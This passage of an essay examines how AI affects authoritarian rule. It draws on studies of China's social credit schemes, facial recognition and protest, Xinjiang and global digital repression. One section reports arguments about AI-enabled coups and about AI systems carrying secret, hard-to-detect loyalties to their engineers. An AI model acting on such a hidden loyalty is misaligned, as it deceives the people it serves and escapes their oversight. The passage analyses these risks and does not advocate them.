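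AI could also help with what Pei sees as the system's greatest weakness, the limited number of people it can watch. He estimates that the two main watch lists cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1 percent of the population, and warns that the system could be overwhelmed if an economic slump drove another 1 percent into protest or other defiance. Software that let each officer follow more people would raise that limit. In a slump, however, the expense would come at a bad time for local governments, which pay about 85 percent of the country's domestic security bill. The equipment also needs constant maintenance, including cleaning the cameras.

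Even then, somebody has to make the arrests. The summary of Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026) states that "seeing is not enforcing". The people who carry out a ruler's orders can shirk, defect or disobey, however good the information they receive.

### The ruler's new dependants

*The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier 2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, considers what happens when rulers try to do without their subordinates. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains in more detail that capable subordinates are dangerous to a dictator, because the general who wins wars is also best placed to start a coup. Dictators therefore tend to promote loyal mediocrities, and their states govern badly. AI seems to offer a way out, since a ruler can use it to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them.

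Gunitsky gives an example of each. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records across more than 150 official databases and flagged 8,700 officials for suspected embezzlement or favouritism towards relatives. Local governments probably found it too effective, and in 2019 they began to withdraw it under pressure from the officials it monitored. Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist, and that such presenters need no salary and cannot be arrested. They also cannot protest as Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022, when she ran onto the set of a Russian news programme with an anti-war sign.

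But somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the systems. The ruler cannot judge this work and so comes to depend on a small group of engineers. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and later auctioned off the empire. The engineers can decide which threats the ruler sees. During a revolt, they could delay an alert by a few hours or switch off a recognition system while they waited to see who would win. The Kremlin already seems to know that it needs such people. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, it gave them deferments from military service and subsidised their mortgages.

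Most autocracies also have to rent advanced AI from abroad. Gunitsky notes that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the giant data centre central to the United Arab Emirates' plans. In June 2026, an American export order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ruler who relied on those models to do half the civil service's work would have lost access to them until then.

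The obvious reply is that rulers may not need the engineers for long. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects the systems to become fully autonomous soon. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a leader could have an AI workforce made loyal to that leader alone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about the same possibility. In a passage Truex quotes, he writes that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be", whereas AI would have no such limits. But Davidson and colleagues also warn that AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so a ruler who got rid of the engineers might unknowingly rely on AI that still followed their instructions.

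In the meantime, a few hundred engineers are easier to watch and pay than a whole bureaucracy. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats to use AI surveillance to root out officials who deliberately work slowly, leak information or refuse to cooperate. Such officials have often protected citizens from the worst orders. A ruler who removed them could escape their restraint while still depending on the engineers.

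Gunitsky and Schneier's argument mainly concerns how safe dictators are, while Diamond is writing about everyone else's freedom. If the engineers helped a rival take power, the rival would inherit the cameras, the databases and the records of what people had read and said.

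## Where the two sides differ and what the evidence shows

Diamond's supporters and critics agree that the Chinese government watches its people closely with help from AI. They disagree about how extensive this surveillance is, how well it works, and whether people still feel free. The clearest evidence is on the Social Credit System, which caused much alarm in 2018 and 2019.

### Social credit without a national score

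China does not give every citizen a score. Diamond and Mitchell had expected a mandatory one by 2020, but Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, report that there is no universal scoring scheme at the national level. According to *China's social credit score*, an explainer from the German research institute MERICS, the system's main blueprints did not mention large-scale scoring of individuals. The State Council, China's cabinet, first formally wrote in late 2016 that it would "explore" a system of personal integrity scores. The fear of scoring therefore had some basis, but many people mistook a proposal to explore it for a settled plan.

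China has a patchwork of local scores, blacklists and company ratings. In the spring of 2024, Chen and Grossklags identified 56 local schemes for scoring individuals, one covering Hainan province and the rest run by single cities. Most focus on rewards. A resident with a good score might park more cheaply, borrow library books without a deposit or see a doctor before paying. In Changde, residents earn 20 points for donating to charity and lose 30 for breaking a smoking ban. Hangzhou's scheme has more than five million registered users, while some other cities had not yet chosen a scoring method.

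The emphasis on rewards is partly due to policy. Chinese lawyers had objected to schemes that treated minor misbehaviour, such as eating on the underground, as a question of "credit". In 2019 the national planning agency ordered local governments to use points only for rewards, according to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*. In December 2023 a specialist told The Wire China that the country had entered a "post-social credit era", with many local schemes closed or heavily altered.

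At least one city had gone much further. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarises a 2024 study of a city of one million people by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, who call the city Meritown to hide its identity. Every adult there starts with 1,000 points, and the city's 2019 regulations contain 389 rules for adding or subtracting them. People with the lowest grade face police monitoring. A quarter of the 71 most severe offences are political, and two-thirds of the political offences involve petitioning the local government, which is legal.

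Meritown comes close to what Diamond and Mitchell described in 2018, but it does not need much AI. Staff of village and neighbourhood committees report everyday behaviour, such as how people dispose of their rubbish, and officials look up the points in a list. Liu and Rona-Tas finished their fieldwork in 2022, so the rules may have changed since. Stanford SCCEI counts 19 cities with systems of this kind, far fewer than Chen and Grossklags found, probably because it counts only schemes that punish as well as reward.

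Elsewhere, most punishment comes from blacklists, which record serious violations of the law. The central leadership's current guidelines, *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025), let officials deny government funds, tax breaks and civil service jobs to those on the lists. Any penalty that takes away rights must have a basis in law or regulation. Local governments may score individuals to help decide who gets rewards, but may not use private information in the scoring. The guidelines also call for closer credit supervision of livestreamers and independent online publishers, which could give officials another way to punish critics.

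Much of the recent work on social credit concerns companies. Under the *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), government departments will grade firms from A to D at least once a year. The plan contains no grades for individuals. A national social credit law was still not in force in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

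Local scores could still be linked. Suzhou plans to keep its "Osmanthus score" for residents, offer more rewards to high scorers and seek mutual recognition with other cities' scores, according to its official work plan for social credit (2026). In 2022, ten cities signed an agreement to work towards such recognition. Chen and Grossklags warn that linked local scores could give the state a means of social control across the country without a single national system. For now, though, linking them would mostly let people use their discounts in more places.

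Chen and Grossklags relied on public documents, and they acknowledge that officials may also follow unpublished rules. But a secret score for every citizen would do little to encourage good behaviour, because people cannot respond to a score they do not know about. Pei described political watch lists that the police do keep secret, and these endanger a dissident much more than a low score in Suzhou does.

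### Facial recognition and protest

Whether police AI reduces protest is harder to establish, because police tend to buy it where they expect trouble. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the most careful attempt, matched 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts that the police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. The reports came from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news articles. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

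The agencies bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Simply comparing places with more and less AI would therefore be misleading, because places with a lot of AI might also have a lot of protests, even if the AI was preventing some.

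To get round this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. People are less likely to gather in a thunderstorm, and the police cannot control whether there is one. The researchers predicted unrest in each prefecture from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether the same favourable conditions led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. With every quantity measured in standard deviations from its average, their main estimate is roughly:

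unrest = 0.92 × conditions − 0.01 × AI − 0.23 × conditions × AI

In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, unrest rises by 0.92 when conditions are one standard deviation more favourable to it than usual. Where the police have one standard deviation more AI, it rises by only 0.69, a quarter less. Where they have also bought many high-resolution cameras, the rise is cut by more than half. Cameras without facial recognition had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies. This makes it less likely that the result simply reflects richer or better-run local governments.

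The estimate has weaknesses. Even if the weather is random, police forces don't acquire AI at random, and those that buy a lot of it may differ in other ways that also discourage protest. The main result passes the usual 5 percent test of statistical significance in two of the paper's four versions and only the looser 10 percent test in the others. Weather alone did not predict unrest well, so the method depends on combining it with unrest elsewhere. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott.

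Facial recognition reduced the extra unrest that came with conditions favourable to protest, but it made almost no difference in average conditions. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Their data on unrest end in 2020, before the white-paper protests and before police began adding language models to their systems.

The study gives some support to Feldstein's claim that AI saves labour. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Hiring fewer officers doesn't necessarily mean the force shrank, but this is better evidence than Feldstein had in 2019.

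A newer study with far more protests has similar results. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, combines data on 136,330 protests with camera locations that the researchers identified in 8.2 million street photographs. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city. They reduced protests within about 200 metres, but some of those protests seem to have moved a few streets away. The researchers think that cameras make people careful about where they protest, while facial recognition lets the police stop organisers before a crowd forms. The city-level result is a correlation, so other differences between cities could explain it.

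Public dissent in China has nevertheless kept rising even as digital control has deepened, according to the China Dissent Monitor, which PRIO cites. Many of the disputes are about unpaid wages, seized land or pollution, and censorship does not resolve them. Both findings could be true, since protest might have grown faster without the surveillance. But a state does not have total control over its citizens if they keep protesting in growing numbers, however many protests it prevents.

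### Do people feel free?

A drop in protest could mean that people are content, frightened or unable to organise. The difference matters a great deal for Diamond's idea of control that people hardly notice.

Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that many modern dictators rule by managing what people believe. An informational autocrat holds elections, talks about economic growth and public services, and persuades most citizens that the government is competent. Open violence would spoil this image. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, Singapore's leader Lee Kuan Yew told China's premier, Li Peng, that he had once ended a student sit-in by cutting off the water and electricity and telling the students' parents that dysentery was going to spread. Li replied that his own government was "completely inexperienced in these matters".

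To test the theory, Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders who took power in non-democracies after 1945 and lasted at least five years. Of those who started in the 1980s, 62 percent had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who started in the 2000s. The share holding more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent for the 1970s group to 16 percent for the 2000s group. Human rights groups now monitor abuses better, so the true fall may be larger.

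These figures support Diamond's view that a dictatorship can do without much visible terror. They also weaken the case that AI is responsible, since most of the leaders in the data took power long before the police had useful AI. Guriev and Treisman give more weight to rising education, and mention surveillance technology as one of several things that help rulers act early. An informational autocrat also wants less control than Diamond's postmodern totalitarian, because he needs people to think well of him but can leave their family life alone.

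Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs in China's far west, is the hardest case for any theory of gentle control to explain. From 2017 the authorities detained Uyghurs and other Muslims, a million or more by common outside estimates, in camps they called vocational training centres. PRIO describes a monitoring system there that combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI-driven risk scores. The system belongs to the police and is closer to the political score that people feared in 2018 than almost anything in the Social Credit System.

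In Xinjiang, China used AI alongside mass detention, not in place of it, and people in detention camps don't have even the appearance of free choice. Guriev and Treisman allow that informational autocrats may use considerable violence against ethnic insurgencies, but detaining civilians on this scale goes far beyond fighting insurgents. Perhaps China governs in two ways, with outward freedom for much of the Han Chinese majority and open coercion for Uyghurs. The main results of *AI-tocracy* apply mostly to the first way of governing. Beraja and colleagues left out contracts signed by provincial governments, and those contracts account for almost 40 percent of Xinjiang's security purchases.

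Surveys may indicate what the majority thinks. In a 2014 BBC poll, 76 percent of Chinese respondents said they felt free from government surveillance. In a 2018 online survey by the political scientist Genia Kostka, about 80 percent of respondents approved of social credit systems.

Some of this support could well be sincere. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, studied Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019 and found that crime fell faster where cameras were denser, particularly crime in public view. People there were also more satisfied with the government and felt more secure. But the University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety* reports that cameras made migrants from other parts of China feel safer only if they had strong social ties.

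The answers have at least two other explanations. Censorship may keep people from learning how much the state watches them. Guriev and Treisman found in worldwide polling that highly educated people in authoritarian states were more aware of censorship and more critical of the government than others. Or respondents may know about the surveillance but give the safe answer because they cannot be sure who will read it.

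These explanations have opposite implications for Diamond. A person who does not know about the surveillance and feels free fits his idea of hidden control. Someone who says she feels free only because she is afraid contradicts it, although she may be just as obedient. The 76 percent could include both kinds of people, and a yes-or-no question cannot distinguish them. The poll was also taken before the police bought most of their facial-recognition systems.

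In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) used two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents to study how awareness that the state seeks control affects acceptance of surveillance measures, from street cameras to phone tracking. If fear inflates approval about equally in every group, comparing the groups can still give some indication of this effect, but not of how many people really approve.

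In a second paper, *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (2025), Chen and Zhan argue that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules by leading them to watch themselves and one another. They expect the effect to fade as people get used to the cameras and learn that rule-breakers seldom face consequences. If so, people who stop noticing surveillance will feel freer but also obey less, so a government would struggle to maintain both obedience and the feeling of freedom.

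### Beyond China

Digital repression has also increased in many other countries. Feldstein and Joshi report that 91 countries scored above the mean for digital repression in 2025, up from 86 in 2021. The mean score rose from 0.12 to 0.16. China, Russia and Myanmar became more repressive, but scores also rose in countries that started low, including the United States, Argentina and Italy.

The rise in the mean is the more useful figure because the number of countries above the mean would stay the same if repression grew by the same amount everywhere. Neither figure measures AI separately. Feldstein and Joshi count surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, and a government can shut down the internet without AI. They consider AI a big factor in the increase because it has become cheap enough for poorer states and has spread well beyond the few repressive governments that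 used it in 2021. The timing fits that explanation, but they also describe elected leaders turning against democratic institutions, which could raise the scores with or without AI.

Some of the equipment comes from China. Beraja and colleagues found that facial-recognition companies became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a security contract in an area with recent unrest. PRIO lists Myanmar's military government among the interested buyers, along with more democratic governments in Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia. PRIO argues that AI may matter more in such countries than in China, because a government that never built a human network like China's can now buy part of the capability ready-made, though not, as Pei pointed out, the network itself.

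Democratic institutions may offer little protection if they exist only on paper. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems from both democracies and autocracies. Tech Policy Press reports that one pattern they identified was "symbolic safeguards", procedures for holding officials to account that nobody really enforces.

Citizens have also used digital technology against their rulers, as Diamond hoped in 2010. Feldstein and Joshi write that young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh used smartphones and social media to turn anger about nepotism into movements that forced their leaders from office. In Hungary, people exposed official corruption and opened channels outside the state-controlled media, which helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. Guriev and Treisman had listed Viktor Orbán's Hungary as an informational autocracy, a system in which the ruler depends on seeming competent, so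 exposing corruption was a serious threat to his power.

Phones and social media played a larger part in these examples than AI did, and none comes from a state that controls the internet as China does. A change of government also doesn't remove the surveillance equipment. PRIO warns that once officials have connected a facial-recognition network to the national identity database, removing it is politically and practically difficult, whoever is in power.
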